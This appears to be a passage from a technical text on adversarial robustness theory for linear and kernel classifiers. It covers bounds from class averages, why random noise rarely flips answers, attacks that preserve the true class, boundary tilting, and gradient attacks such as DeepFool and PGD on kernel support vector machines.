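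The theorem applies to networks before training. To study trained networks, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and enlarged the images from 32 pixels per edge to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. They trained separate convolutional networks for each size, with different strengths of adversarial training. The networks were about equally accurate at all four sizes, but after ordinary training the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grew as √d, and the networks became more vulnerable as the images got larger. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but by then the training had begun to reduce accuracy.

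Pixel copying therefore had opposite effects on these networks and on the linear support vector machine. The way gradient descent trains a linear classifier may explain why. Each training step adds a multiple of a training image to w, so on enlarged images it changes all the weights in a block equally. The random initial differences between weights within a block never affect the training loss, and without weight decay they remain. Adversarial training does reduce them, because it penalises ‖w‖₁. It is less clear whether the same thing happens in deep networks, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradients stayed much larger on the test set than on the training set, and suggested that networks may keep their initial behaviour away from the training points.

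They attributed the vulnerability to the classifier, whereas some theorems derive it from data spread over many dimensions. But the data still limit how robust a linear classifier can be, whatever the training method.

### The limit set by the class averages

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard derived this limit from the distance between the average inputs of the two classes. Their 2015 paper, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measures robustness by the ℓ2 boundary distance averaged over all inputs. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that a linear classifier makes no errors. The average of |f(x)| is then half the difference between the average scores of the positive and the negative class. Since the score is linear, this equals

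½ w·(x̄₊ − x̄₋),

where x̄₊ and x̄₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. It is at most ½‖w‖₂‖x̄₊ − x̄₋‖₂, and dividing by ‖w‖₂ gives the average boundary distance. No error-free linear classifier can therefore have an average ℓ2 distance greater than half the distance between the class averages.

If b = 0 and the classifier misclassifies a fraction R of inputs, the limit rises by 2MR, where M is the length of the longest input. The limit must account for errors because a classifier that ignores its input can be perfectly robust.

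Hölder's inequality extends the argument to other norms. For ℓ∞, the limit is half the largest difference between the class averages in any single pixel. If the average images of two classes differ by at most 0.1 in every pixel, an error-free linear classifier has an average ℓ∞ distance of at most 0.05, however many pixels there are. In the example with weak hints, the class averages are 2μ√d = 6 apart in ℓ2, and the average ℓ2 distance is half of that, 3. This is as large as the limit allows, so a better training method could not make the classifier less vulnerable.

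Fawzi and colleagues illustrate the limit with square images that contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical-line images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can't use the direction of the line, as people would, because the two classes have the same average image over all line positions, apart from the shift in brightness. Comparing the sum of the pixels with a threshold separates the classes perfectly for any a > 0, but no linear classifier does so when a = 0.

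The total-brightness classifier has a boundary distance of a√d in ℓ2 and a in ℓ∞. The ℓ2 distance is half the distance between the class averages, so no other error-free linear classifier has a larger average ℓ2 distance. If a = 0.1/√d, the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 for every d. For images of 50 by 50 pixels, the ℓ∞ distance is then 0.002, about half the gap between adjacent brightness levels in an 8-bit file.

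The images are easy to tell apart, and a more flexible classifier can be much more robust. For 2-by-2-pixel images, Fawzi and colleagues give a quadratic score that depends on the direction of the line and has an ℓ2 distance of 0.71 for every value of a.

They also tested linear support vector machines on two real tasks: telling 4s from 5s in MNIST, after small random shifts of the digits, and telling airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to an ℓ2 length of 1.

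| | 4s and 5s | Airplanes and automobiles |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | 7.0% | 21.3% |
| Half the distance between class averages | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Average boundary distance | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Average distance to the nearest training image of the other class | 0.72 | 0.39 |

The boundary was about nine times closer than the nearest image of the other class. A limit based on the class averages alone would predict this vulnerability, but the full limit is much looser because these classifiers make errors. For the airplanes and automobiles, a training error of 14.5% adds at least 0.29 to the limit of 0.06. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a far more robust linear classifier with the same error rate exists.

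### Why random noise does so little

In high dimension, random noise of the same length as a successful adversarial perturbation almost never changes a linear classifier's answer. Noise of ℓ2 length r changes the score f(x) by r‖w‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the noise and w. Take d perpendicular axes, one of them along w. The squared cosines of the angles between the noise and these axes add up to 1. Random noise favours no axis, so each squared cosine averages 1/d, and a typical cosine is about 1/√d in size. The noise therefore shifts the score by about r‖w‖₂/√d. For this shift to be as large as |f(x)|, r must be about √d times the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖₂.

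In the 784-weight example, √d is 28 and the boundary distance is 0.71, so the noise needs a length of about 28 × 0.71 = 20. Noise of this length changes a typical pixel by 0.71, most of the way from black to white, while the worst-case perturbation changes each pixel by only 0.026. The noise still flips the answer in only about one draw in six, because half the draws move the score away from the boundary and many of the others don't move it far enough. To flip the answer in 1% of draws, the noise needs a length of about 8.6, or 12 times the boundary distance.

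The chance of a flip drops steeply for shorter noise. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, considered noise drawn evenly from a ball around an input near a flat boundary. If the radius of the ball is c times the boundary distance, with c at least 1, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − 1/c²)^(d/2).

With d = 784, this is below 1% for c = 10, about 6 in 100 million for c = 5, and less than 10⁻⁴⁹ for c = 2. Someone who tests a classifier by adding moderate noise would need an impossibly large number of samples to find a perturbation that an attacker can compute from the weights in one step.

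Fawzi and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on how much longer random noise must be than the smallest adversarial perturbation to change a classifier's answer. For noise, they used the greatest length that changes the answer in at most a given share of draws, averaged over all inputs. For a share of 1% and d = 784, their theorem puts this length between 8.6 and 19 times the average distance to the boundary. On the 4s and 5s, they measured 0.97 for noise and 0.08 for the smallest perturbation, a ratio of 12. On the photographs, where d = 3,072, they measured 0.94 and 0.04, a ratio of about 24. The predicted ratios are also 12 and 24, from the formula √d / 2.33, where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed variable exceeds 1% of the time.

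Support vector machines with polynomial kernels of degree 2 and 3 had similar ratios, between 10 and 12 on the digits and between 22 and 25 on the photographs. Fawzi and colleagues gave no noise distance for the Gaussian kernel. A classifier with this kernel often assigns small pockets of the input space to one class and everything else to the other, so for inputs of the second class there may be no noise length that flips 1% of draws.

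The factor of √d holds for every weight vector only if both the noise and the attack have an ℓ2 limit. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, drew noise evenly from the set of perturbations allowed by an ℓp budget. Up to constants that depend on the chosen share of flips, the noise must exceed the worst-case perturbation by a factor of

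d^(1/p) ‖w‖_q / ‖w‖₂,

where ℓq is the dual norm. For ℓ∞, the factor is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This is 28 in the 784-weight example and √k if a classifier uses k equally large weights. With a single nonzero weight, it is 1, because only one pixel matters and the attacker has no advantage from coordinating many. For ℓ1, a single nonzero weight gives a factor of d, since the noise spreads its budget over all the pixels while the attacker spends everything on one.

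This also explains why storing an image in 8 bits has little effect on a classifier that an attacker can fool with changes of the same size. Rounding changes each pixel by up to half a step, or 1/510, and the errors are close to random. In the 784-weight example, these errors shift the score by about 0.003, whereas changes of 1/510 that match the signs of the weights shift it by 0.15.

If the boundary is curved, the factor may differ from √d. Noise that is √d times as long as the boundary distance D moves the input mostly parallel to the boundary. If the boundary has a radius of curvature ρ, it bends away from its tangent plane by about (√d D)²/(2ρ) = dD²/(2ρ) over this distance. This is small compared with D only if ρ is much larger than dD/2. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that the √d rule holds, up to constants, if the radius is at least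 5dD times a constant that depends on the required certainty. It also proves a similar rule for attacks confined to a random subspace. A boundary that is almost flat over the distance D that an attacker moves may still be too curved for the rule to hold.

### Two overlapping balls

The calculations so far are for a single input at a known distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also calculated what fraction of a population of inputs is vulnerable. In their model, each class occupies a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are 2s apart. The classifier's boundary is flat and lies halfway between the centres. If s = 0.05, the balls overlap almost completely, and in two or three dimensions the classifier would be little better than guessing.

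In high dimension, the classifier is nearly always right. A random point in a ball is at most 1 from the centre, and that distance is spread over d coordinates, so its coordinate along any one axis is typically only about 1/√d. Nearly all the points of a class therefore lie close to the plane through their ball's centre parallel to the boundary, so their distance from the boundary is close to s. If the points are spread evenly, the classifier's error rate is at most ½(1 − s²)^(d/2). With s = 0.05, this is 1.1% for d = 3,072 and about 2 in a million for d = 10,000. Sutton and colleagues also allow uneven distributions whose density never exceeds a fixed multiple of the even density. The bound is then multiplied by the same factor.

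The same concentration makes almost every input vulnerable. With d = 10,000, an adversarial perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.1 can make the classifier err on all but about 2 inputs in a million, although a typical input lies nearly 1 from the centre of its ball. A random perturbation of length 0.1 causes an error with probability at most 3 in 100,000, and one of length 0.5 with probability at most 0.4%. For a random perturbation of length 2.5 (50 times s), the bound is a weak 36% at this dimension, but it falls to about 2 in a billion for d = 196,608, the number of values in a 256 × 256 colour image.

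As with any linear classifier, a single gradient gives an attacker the best direction. The same perturbation also works on almost the whole class, because nearly all its inputs are about the same distance from the boundary. For d = 10,000, a perturbation that moves one input 0.1 past the boundary fails to flip a second random input of the same class in only about 7 cases in a million.

These results compare perturbations of a fixed ℓ2 length. Sutton and colleagues caution that a fixed amount of noise per pixel has an ℓ2 length that grows as √d, so its chance of changing the classifier's answer need not vanish as d grows. In any dimension, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every pixel moves an input by about 0.05 towards or away from a flat boundary, so it changes the answer for an input at an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 from that boundary in about one draw in six. The chance of an error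 also depends on how well separated the classes are. In another of Sutton and colleagues' models, the typical distance to the boundary shrinks to zero as d grows, and random noise keeps a constant chance of causing an error.

Sutton and colleagues compared the theory with neural networks trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random perturbations. Random perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack changed the predicted class of 2.6% of these images at least once, and perturbations up to ten times as long did so for 41%.

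Noise was thus far less effective than the attack, but far more effective than it would be if the boundary were flat. For d = 3,072 and noise up to ten times the boundary distance, the bound for a flat boundary gives at most a 0.02% chance of even one flip in 2,000 draws. Either the boundaries of these networks curve towards many of the images, or the attack missed shorter perturbations and so overestimated the boundary distance.

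Noise is also a poor substitute for attacks during training. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that zero-mean noise has an expected inner product of zero with any fixed vector, so in many cases it barely changes the score and may even make the training example easier. They tested this with a maxout neural network on MNIST images, using an FGSM budget of 0.25. The error rate under attack was 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random changes of +0.25 or −0.25 to each pixel, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

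## Attacks that leave the true class unchanged

Under the error-region definition, an attack fails if it moves an input across both the learned boundary and the true one, because the classifier's new answer is then correct. How often this happens depends on the angle between the two boundaries. Suppose the true class is the sign of w\*·x and a trained classifier predicts the sign of ŵ·x, where w\* and ŵ are the vectors of true and learned weights. The cosine of the angle θ between these vectors is called the overlap. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

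Let D = |ŵ·x| / ‖ŵ‖₂ be the ℓ2 distance from x to the learned boundary, and D\* = |w\*·x| / ‖w\*‖₂ the distance to the true one. If the classifier is right about x, the shortest attack moves x by slightly more than D along ŵ or against it. This brings x closer to the true boundary by D cos θ, so the true class stays the same if

D\* > D cos θ.

Petersen and Zech's textbook gives a version of this alignment condition that also accounts for the small overshoot. With an overlap of 0.9 and D = 0.5, the input must lie more than 0.45 from the true boundary for its true class to stay the same. With an overlap of 1, the two boundaries coincide, D\* equals D, and the overshoot changes the true class too.

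### Keeping the true score fixed

When the condition fails, an attacker may still cross the learned boundary somewhere else. Vilucchio and colleagues use the term "consistent attacks" for perturbations that flip the classifier's answer without changing the true score w\*·x. Since a perturbation δ changes the true score by w\*·δ, a consistent attack must be perpendicular to w\*. This is stricter than keeping the true class, because a score can fall from 3 to 1 without changing sign. The number of inputs open to consistent attacks is therefore a lower limit on the number open to class-preserving attacks, and the number open to any attack is an upper limit.

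If δ is perpendicular to w\*, then ŵ·δ = (ŵ − t w\*)·δ for every number t, because the subtracted term is zero. By Hölder's inequality, this change in score is at most ‖ŵ − t w\*‖∗ ‖δ‖. The tightest limit comes from the t that makes ‖ŵ − t w\*‖∗ smallest. Call this smallest value R. It is the distance, in the dual norm, from ŵ to the line through w\*. By a standard result of convex analysis, some perpendicular δ reaches the limit, so a consistent attack with budget ε exists exactly when

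ε R ≥ |ŵ·x|.

The unrestricted condition has ‖ŵ‖∗ in place of R. Since t = 0 gives ‖ŵ‖∗, R is never larger.

For ℓ2, the nearest point on the line is the projection of ŵ onto it. Subtracting this projection leaves the part of ŵ perpendicular to w\*, which has length ‖ŵ‖₂ sin θ. The smallest consistent attack points along this part and has length D / sin θ. With an overlap of 0.9, sin θ is 0.436, so the attack must be 2.3 times as long as an unrestricted one. The smallest perturbation that merely keeps the true class has length between D and D / sin θ.

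In other norms, the restriction may increase the perturbation size the attacker needs by much more, or not at all. In the 784-weight example, each learned weight is +0.1 or −0.1 and the score is 2. Suppose the true weights have the same sizes but 40 have the opposite sign, which gives an overlap of 0.898 with the learned weights.

| Norm limiting δ | ‖ŵ‖∗ | R | Unrestricted distance | Consistent distance |
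|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 2.8 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 1.62 |
| ℓ∞ | 78.4 | 8 | 0.026 | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20 | 20 |

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker moves the 40 disputed pixels by 0.25 each and moves the other 744 by about 0.013 each to cancel the effect on the true score. Under an ℓ1 limit, the attacker divides the budget equally between the two groups. The effects on the true score cancel, while each unit of change moves the learned score by the full 0.1.

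### How many inputs are vulnerable

If the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance Σ, the score ŵ·x is Gaussian with variance ŵᵀΣŵ. The share of inputs for which a consistent attack exists is then

2Φ(εR / √(ŵᵀΣŵ)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Now let the coordinates be independent with variance 1/d, so that inputs have a typical ℓ2 norm of 1. For ℓ2 attacks, the share becomes

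2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1.

For an overlap of 0.9, ε = 0.1 (a tenth of the input's length) and d = 100, the number inside Φ is 0.1 × 10 × 0.436 = 0.436, and about 34% of inputs are vulnerable. Raising d to 2,500 increases that number to 2.18 and the vulnerable share to about 97%. The classifier's error rate is 14% in both cases, because it errs on the inputs that fall between the two boundaries, which make up a fraction θ/π of all inputs.

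The share grows because a typical input lies only about 1/√d from the learned boundary, which is 0.1 for d = 100 and 0.02 for d = 2,500. It lies just as close to the true boundary, so at d = 2,500 an unrestricted perturbation of length 0.1 could change the true class of almost every input. The model therefore has no gap between the classes, and its percentages don't carry over to data with a wide gap.

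Perfect alignment makes consistent attacks impossible. If ŵ lies on the line through w\*, then R = 0, and no perturbation that preserves the true score can change the learned score. Near-perfect alignment helps only if it improves as d grows. To keep the share at 34% when d rises from 100 to 2,500, sin θ must fall to a fifth of its original value. At that angle, the overlap is 0.996 and the classifier's ordinary error is 2.8%.

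Vilucchio and colleagues separate misalignment that a better training method could remove from misalignment caused by limited data. If the true weights come from a continuous distribution, even the best possible estimator stays slightly misaligned at any fixed ratio n/d of training points to dimensions, and its error falls in proportion to d/n. If the true weights are sparse or discrete, exact recovery can become possible once n/d passes a threshold.

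Sparse learned weights can also weaken ℓ∞ attacks at a given overlap. R is at most ‖ŵ‖₁, which is at most √k ‖ŵ‖₂ if only k weights are nonzero. For dense weights with random errors, R grows as √d ‖ŵ‖₂. Sparsity alone does not weaken ℓ2 attacks in this model, because their effect depends only on the angle.

### Error measures and extra parameters

The 34% includes inputs that the classifier gets wrong before the attack, and flipping those answers corrects them. Vilucchio and colleagues use three error measures to count only the damage an attack does. The last column gives their values for the d = 100 example, assuming noiseless labels.

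| Measure | An input counts if | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Robust error | some perturbation within the budget gives a wrong answer for the original label | 68.4% |
| Consistent robust error | some such perturbation also preserves the true score | 36.8% |
| Consistent boundary error | the answer is right at first, and a perturbation that preserves the true score makes it wrong | 22.4% |

A zero perturbation is always within the budget, so inputs that are already misclassified count towards the first two measures. The consistent robust error is therefore the ordinary error, here 14.4%, plus the consistent boundary error.

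Vilucchio and colleagues used these measures to ask whether a classifier with more parameters is easier to attack. In their model, d hidden coordinates determine the true class, and the classifier receives p features and has one weight for each. If p is below d, the classifier receives noisy copies of only p hidden coordinates. If p exceeds d, the extra features contain only noise. The noise in each feature has variance 1/p. The attacker perturbs the hidden coordinates.

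They tuned the strength of adversarial training and of the weight penalty for each setting, then varied p/n, the number of parameters per training point. Over the range they plotted, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stayed about level or rose slightly as p/n grew, while the consistent robust error fell. The ordinary error must therefore have fallen by more than the boundary error rose. One likely reason is that the noise in each informative feature shrinks as p grows. More training data reduced all three errors, but the best number of features depended on the amount of data.

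For very large p/n, the trends in the two consistent errors reverse. Vilucchio and colleagues proved this for logistic loss with ℓ2 limits in both training and attack, with n/d held fixed. The learned weights lose their alignment with the true rule, so the ordinary error rises towards 50% and the consistent robust error rises with it. The consistent boundary error falls, because a classifier close to guessing gives fewer correct answers that an attack could change. The proof doesn't cover the ordinary robust error.

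They also replaced the linear classifier with a two-layer neural network, with d = 1,000 and p between 1,000 and 16,000. The robust and boundary errors rose with p and the consistent robust error fell, as in the linear model before the reversal. On two image tasks, 0s against 1s in MNIST and sandals against ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, they replaced the real labels with those from a known linear rule. The consistent boundary error again rose with the number of parameters, but the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on n/d.

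### Allowing a small change along the signal

Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, use a looser restriction. Their two classes are equally common Gaussian clouds, scaled here so that every coordinate has standard deviation 1. The centres are 2M apart along the signal direction, which is also the direction of the ideal classifier's weights. Moving one class's inputs by 2M towards the other class's centre gives them the other class's distribution, so no classifier can resist this perturbation. Shi and Ding therefore call an adversarial example strong only if the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of at most ε and a component of at most κ along the signal direction.

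The attacker spends β = min(ε cos θ, κ) along the signal and the rest of the budget at right angles to it. This moves the input towards the learned boundary by

g = β cos θ + √(ε² − β²) sin θ.

When κ = 0, g is ε sin θ, the same as for a consistent ℓ2 attack. When κ is at least ε cos θ, the restriction has no effect and g is ε. If the classifier's boundary passes midway between the centres, its error rate under attack is 1 − Φ(M cos θ − g), which includes inputs it already misclassifies.

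One of Shi and Ding's settings has d = 361, M = 4, ε = 5.7 and κ = 1.2. The budget is 30% of the typical length of the noise in an input. Their formulas give these error rates:

| | Ideal classifier | Classifier with overlap 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.003% | 0.016% |
| Unrestricted attack | 95.5% | 98.2% |
| Strong attack | 0.26% | 46% |

The two classifiers differ clearly only under the strong attack. They are almost equally good without an attack, and both fail under an unrestricted one. If the budget ε stays at a fixed fraction of the noise length, it grows as √d. Because g contains ε sin θ, θ must shrink faster than 1/√d for the error under strong attacks to approach the ideal classifier's, although any small angle is enough for a low ordinary error. An unrestricted attack of this size is even harder to resist, because M itself must grow as √d.

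Shi and Ding tested the formulas on linear support vector machines. They generated 19-by-19-pixel images in which only the centre pixel carries the signal, trained on 4,000 images, tested on 1,000, and repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The measured error rates matched the formulas closely. The machines misclassified few images once M exceeded 2, but at that point they were still vulnerable to strong attacks.

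Shi and Ding brought the error on these images under strong attacks close to the ideal classifier's by keeping the ten weights with the largest absolute values and setting the others to zero. This method failed when they spread the same signal evenly over all the pixels. The two datasets differ only by a rotation, so the method depends on knowing in advance that a few pixels contain the signal.

Shi and Ding conclude that designers should aim for robustness to strong attacks only. To support this, they show two altered versions of an MNIST "1", each at an ℓ2 distance of about 2.3 from the original. One fools a neural network. They made the other by hand so that a person would no longer read it as a 1. A classifier robust to every perturbation of that length would have to label both images "1". The example is a fair objection to large ℓ2 budgets, but their alternative requires a known signal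 direction, which they acknowledge is hard to define outside simple models like theirs.

### How a boundary tilts

Tanay and Griffin explain how training can produce an accurate classifier with badly misaligned weights. Suppose direction a separates the classes and the data hardly vary along a perpendicular direction z. Training can then tilt the weights away from a and towards z with little loss of accuracy. After a tilt by angle φ, the weight vector is a cos φ + z sin φ. If all inputs have a z-coordinate near zero, the score is close to (a·x) cos φ. The score keeps its sign, but each input's distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of cos φ.

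In Tanay and Griffin's example, the data are Gaussian and the variance along z is a millionth of that along a. Increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the classifier's answers, but it cuts the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth. If a is also the true direction, a perturbation along z leaves the true score unchanged, so it is a consistent attack.

Real images don't come with a known true direction, so Tanay and Griffin measured misalignment from the nearest-centroid classifier, whose weight vector is the difference between the class averages. They trained linear support vector machines with seven strengths of regularisation on 3s and 7s from MNIST. The angle from the nearest-centroid weights was 4° with the strongest regularisation and 83° with the weakest. The test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With weak regularisation, the training error approached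 zero, the test error rose, and the weights tilted towards directions in which the images vary little. The perturbations became barely visible and looked like random noise.

Regularisation alone doesn't reliably prevent tilting, because its effect depends on how the pixels are scaled. When Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle was 86°. Rescaling makes small variations near the edge of the image as large as those in the digit, so the classifier gives the edge pixels large weights. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes this kind of tilting from neural networks.

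Tanay and Griffin also built a task to show that a linear classifier with many inputs need not have adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, so the input dimension is 10,000. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows these weights to the boundary turns the right half grey, and going further produces a real image of the other class. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, keeping the dimension the same. The boundary of a support vector machine forced to fit every training image tilted by 87°, which made it easy to attack, while the boundary of one allowed to make errors tilted by only 3°.

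### Where the accounts disagree

In all these accounts, class-preserving attacks exploit the part of the learned weights perpendicular to the direction that determines the class, but that direction differs between accounts. In Shi and Ding's model, the ideal weights point along the difference between the class averages, so measuring the angle from the nearest-centroid classifier would give the same result as measuring it from the ideal weights. In Vilucchio and colleagues' Gaussian model, the difference between the class averages is proportional to Σw\*, which can differ in direction from w\* when the data vary more in some directions than in others. A nearest-centroid classifier would then be open to consistent attacks, even though Tanay and Griffin use it as the reference for the weakest adversarial examples.

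Tanay and Griffin attribute the strongest attacks to overfitting and say that suitable regularisation prevents them. Vilucchio and colleagues find that with limited data, no estimator can remove all the misalignment. Both claims can be true of the same classifier if regularisation prevents a tilt of 80° but leaves one of a few degrees. The Gaussian formula shows that a few degrees can matter when d is large.

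Whether attacks that leave the true class unchanged matter depends on the data, and this accounts for much of the disagreement about dimension. In the black-and-white task, half of the pixels indicate the class, so the score grows with d. In the Gaussian example, the true direction has no more variance than any of the other d − 1 directions. Suppose instead that half of the total variance lies along w\* and the rest is spread evenly over the other directions. With an overlap of 0.9, ε = 0.1 and d = 2,500, about 5% of inputs are then open to a consistent ℓ2 attack, compared with 97% in the Gaussian example, and this share hardly changes as d grows further.

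## How gradient attacks work on kernel classifiers

The gradient of a kernel score changes as the input moves, so an attacker has to recompute it along the way, and the gradient may not point towards the nearest part of the boundary.

### Where the gradient points

The gradient of f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b is the sum of the kernel's gradients, each multiplied by αᵢ. Biggio and colleagues give the kernel gradients for the Gaussian and polynomial kernels. With the Gaussian kernel, the score's gradient is

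∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (xᵢ − x).

Each training point with a positive αᵢ adds an arrow to the gradient pointing from x towards that point, and each one with a negative αᵢ adds an arrow pointing away from it. An attacker lowers the score by moving x against the sum of these arrows, away from the positive training points and towards the negative ones. A training point at distance r adds an arrow of length 2|αᵢ|γr exp(−γr²). For a given αᵢ and γ = 0.5, this length peaks at r = 1 and is about 30,000 times smaller at r = 5, so distant training points add very little to the gradient.

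If the kernel is very wide, the exponentials are all close to 1. Training a support vector machine makes the αᵢ add up to zero, so the terms in x cancel and the gradient is close to 2γ Σ αᵢxᵢ everywhere. The classifier is therefore almost linear. With a narrower kernel, the terms in x no longer cancel, so the gradient contains a multiple of x. This may explain why, when Su and Li attacked classifiers that tell 1s from 8s, the perturbations looked more like the digit under attack as they raised γ from 0.00001 to 0.09.

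For the polynomial kernel (x·z + k)^m, the gradient is

∇f(x) = m Σ αᵢ (x·xᵢ + k)^(m−1) xᵢ,

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Take the kernel (x·z)² and two training points, (1, 1) with α = ¼ and (1, −1) with α = −¼. The score simplifies to x₁x₂, and its boundary consists of the two coordinate axes. At the input (0.2, 0.5), the score is 0.1 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.2).

### Why there is no distance formula

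Su and Li looked for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that takes a positive score down to −τ, where τ is a small tolerance. At the minimum, δ has to satisfy two conditions for some positive number μ:

2δ + μ∇f(x + δ) = 0 and f(x + δ) = −τ.

The first condition means that the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. For a linear classifier, ∇f is always w, and the two conditions give the explicit ℓ2 formula. For a kernel classifier, the unknown δ also appears inside the gradient, within every exponential or power. The conditions then form a system of d + 1 nonlinear equations, which generally has no explicit solution.

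The equations can also have several solutions, because the set of inputs on the far side of a curved boundary need not be convex. In the example with score x₁x₂, ignoring the tolerance, the perturbations (−0.2, 0) and (0, −0.5) both move the input (0.2, 0.5) to the boundary at a right angle. A numerical solver that starts near the second solution may stop there, even though that perturbation is 2.5 times as long as the first.

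Su and Li proved that a suitable perturbation always exists if τ is small enough, because the attacker can move the input to a correctly classified training point of the other class. They solved the equations with a general-purpose routine. They changed the predicted class of all 366 of their MNIST digits with Gaussian and polynomial kernels, and of all 4,038 of their CIFAR-10 images of dogs and trucks with a Gaussian kernel (γ = 0.001). A changed class shows only that the input crossed the boundary somewhere, so these results don't establish Su and Li's claim that their perturbations are the smallest possible.

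### Descending the score

Biggio and colleagues gave up the search for the smallest perturbation. Their attacker lowers the score as far as possible within a distance limit, because a defender could catch an input that has only just crossed the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. From the original input, the attack repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current input and scale it to length 1.
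2. Move a fixed distance against it.
3. If the new input is beyond the limit, project it back onto the edge of the allowed region.
4. Stop when a step lowers the objective by less than a small constant.

(The printed stopping rule subtracts the two values in the wrong order. Taken literally, it would end the attack after the first step that lowered the objective.)

In the simplest version, the attack minimizes the score. This works if the boundary encloses the malicious examples, because any path that leads far enough away from them ends on the legitimate side. If the boundary instead encloses the legitimate examples, moving away from the malicious ones may lead to a flat region far from all the data, where the score is still positive. Training does little to control the score that far from the data.

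To repair this, Biggio and colleagues subtract an estimate of how densely legitimate examples surround the input. The objective becomes

F(x) = f(x) − (λ/n₋) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n₋ legitimate examples, d(x, xᵢ) is a distance, h sets how far each example's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the whole term. Its gradient draws the input towards legitimate examples even where the score is flat. It also helps an attacker who has only a substitute for the target classifier, because the two are more likely to agree near real data. The price is a less direct path, which may need a larger perturbation to reach the same score.

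The first target was a linear support vector machine trained on 100 MNIST images to tell 3s from 7s. Without the density term, the attack soon turned a 3 into an image that was classified as a 7 but hardly resembled one. With the density term weighted at λ = 10, the classifier's score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

The main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The classifiers counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since deleting an object may corrupt the file. Biggio and colleagues set each classifier's threshold to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. At that threshold, linear support vector machines missed almost every malicious file once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords. The best attack on these linear classifiers is the ℓ1 attack for coordinates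 with a limited range, since each count can only rise, up to a cap of 100.

The plain attack was less effective against classifiers with a Gaussian kernel than against linear ones. For γ = 1, however, adding the density term made evasion much more frequent, so part of that resistance came from gradient descent stopping at points that did not evade the classifier. Linear classifiers have no such stopping points, and against them the density term only slowed the attack down.

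### Repeated linearisation and projected steps

DeepFool approaches the boundary by repeatedly treating the score as linear. For an ℓ2 attack on a two-class score, it moves x by −f(x)∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂², the shortest perturbation that would bring the score to zero if the gradient stayed constant. It then recomputes the score and gradient and repeats the step until the predicted class changes. For the score x₁x₂, the first step takes (0.2, 0.5) to about (0.028, 0.431), where the score is 0.012. The second step reaches (0.0001, 0.429), almost on the boundary. The total perturbation has length 0.212, while the distance from the starting point to the boundary is 0.2, so DeepFool gets to the boundary quickly but not quite at its nearest point.

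If the budget is fixed, a single step may fail because it is too long. With ε = 0.25, FGSM moves (0.2, 0.5) to (−0.05, 0.25) and flips the answer. With ε = 0.6, it moves the same input to (−0.4, −0.1), past both axes, and the score is positive again. A larger budget can never make the best attack worse, but it can make a one-step attack worse. PGD avoids this by taking shorter steps. With ε = 0.6 and steps of 0.05 per coordinate, it crosses the first axis at the fifth step. Beyond it, the gradient with respect to x₂ changes sign, so PGD starts to raise x₂ instead of lowering it, and the score goes on falling. (The condition under which a single step is enough depends on how much the gradient changes before the boundary.)

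The right step length depends on the kernel. A Gaussian kernel value changes substantially over a distance of about 1/√(2γ), which is 7 for γ = 0.01 and 0.7 for γ = 1. A step that suits the first kernel may jump over whole regions where the second changes. AutoPGD, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, adjusts the step automatically. It starts with long steps and checks at set intervals whether the loss has improved enough. If not, it halves the step length and resumes from the best point it has found. The step no longer has to be tuned for each γ, but AutoPGD still relies on the gradient for its direction.

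### When the gradient vanishes

A classifier with one input coordinate and two training points is enough to show how this can fail. Let

f(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²),

and attack the input x = 0, which sits exactly on the positive training point. By symmetry, the boundary is at 0.5 for every γ. The first exponential is at its peak at x = 0, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. The second contributes −2γ exp(−γ).

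| γ | Score at 0 | Gradient at 0 | Score-to-gradient ratio | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | −0.74 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −0.0009 | 1,100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.00 | −7 × 10⁻⁴² | 10⁴¹ | 0.5 |

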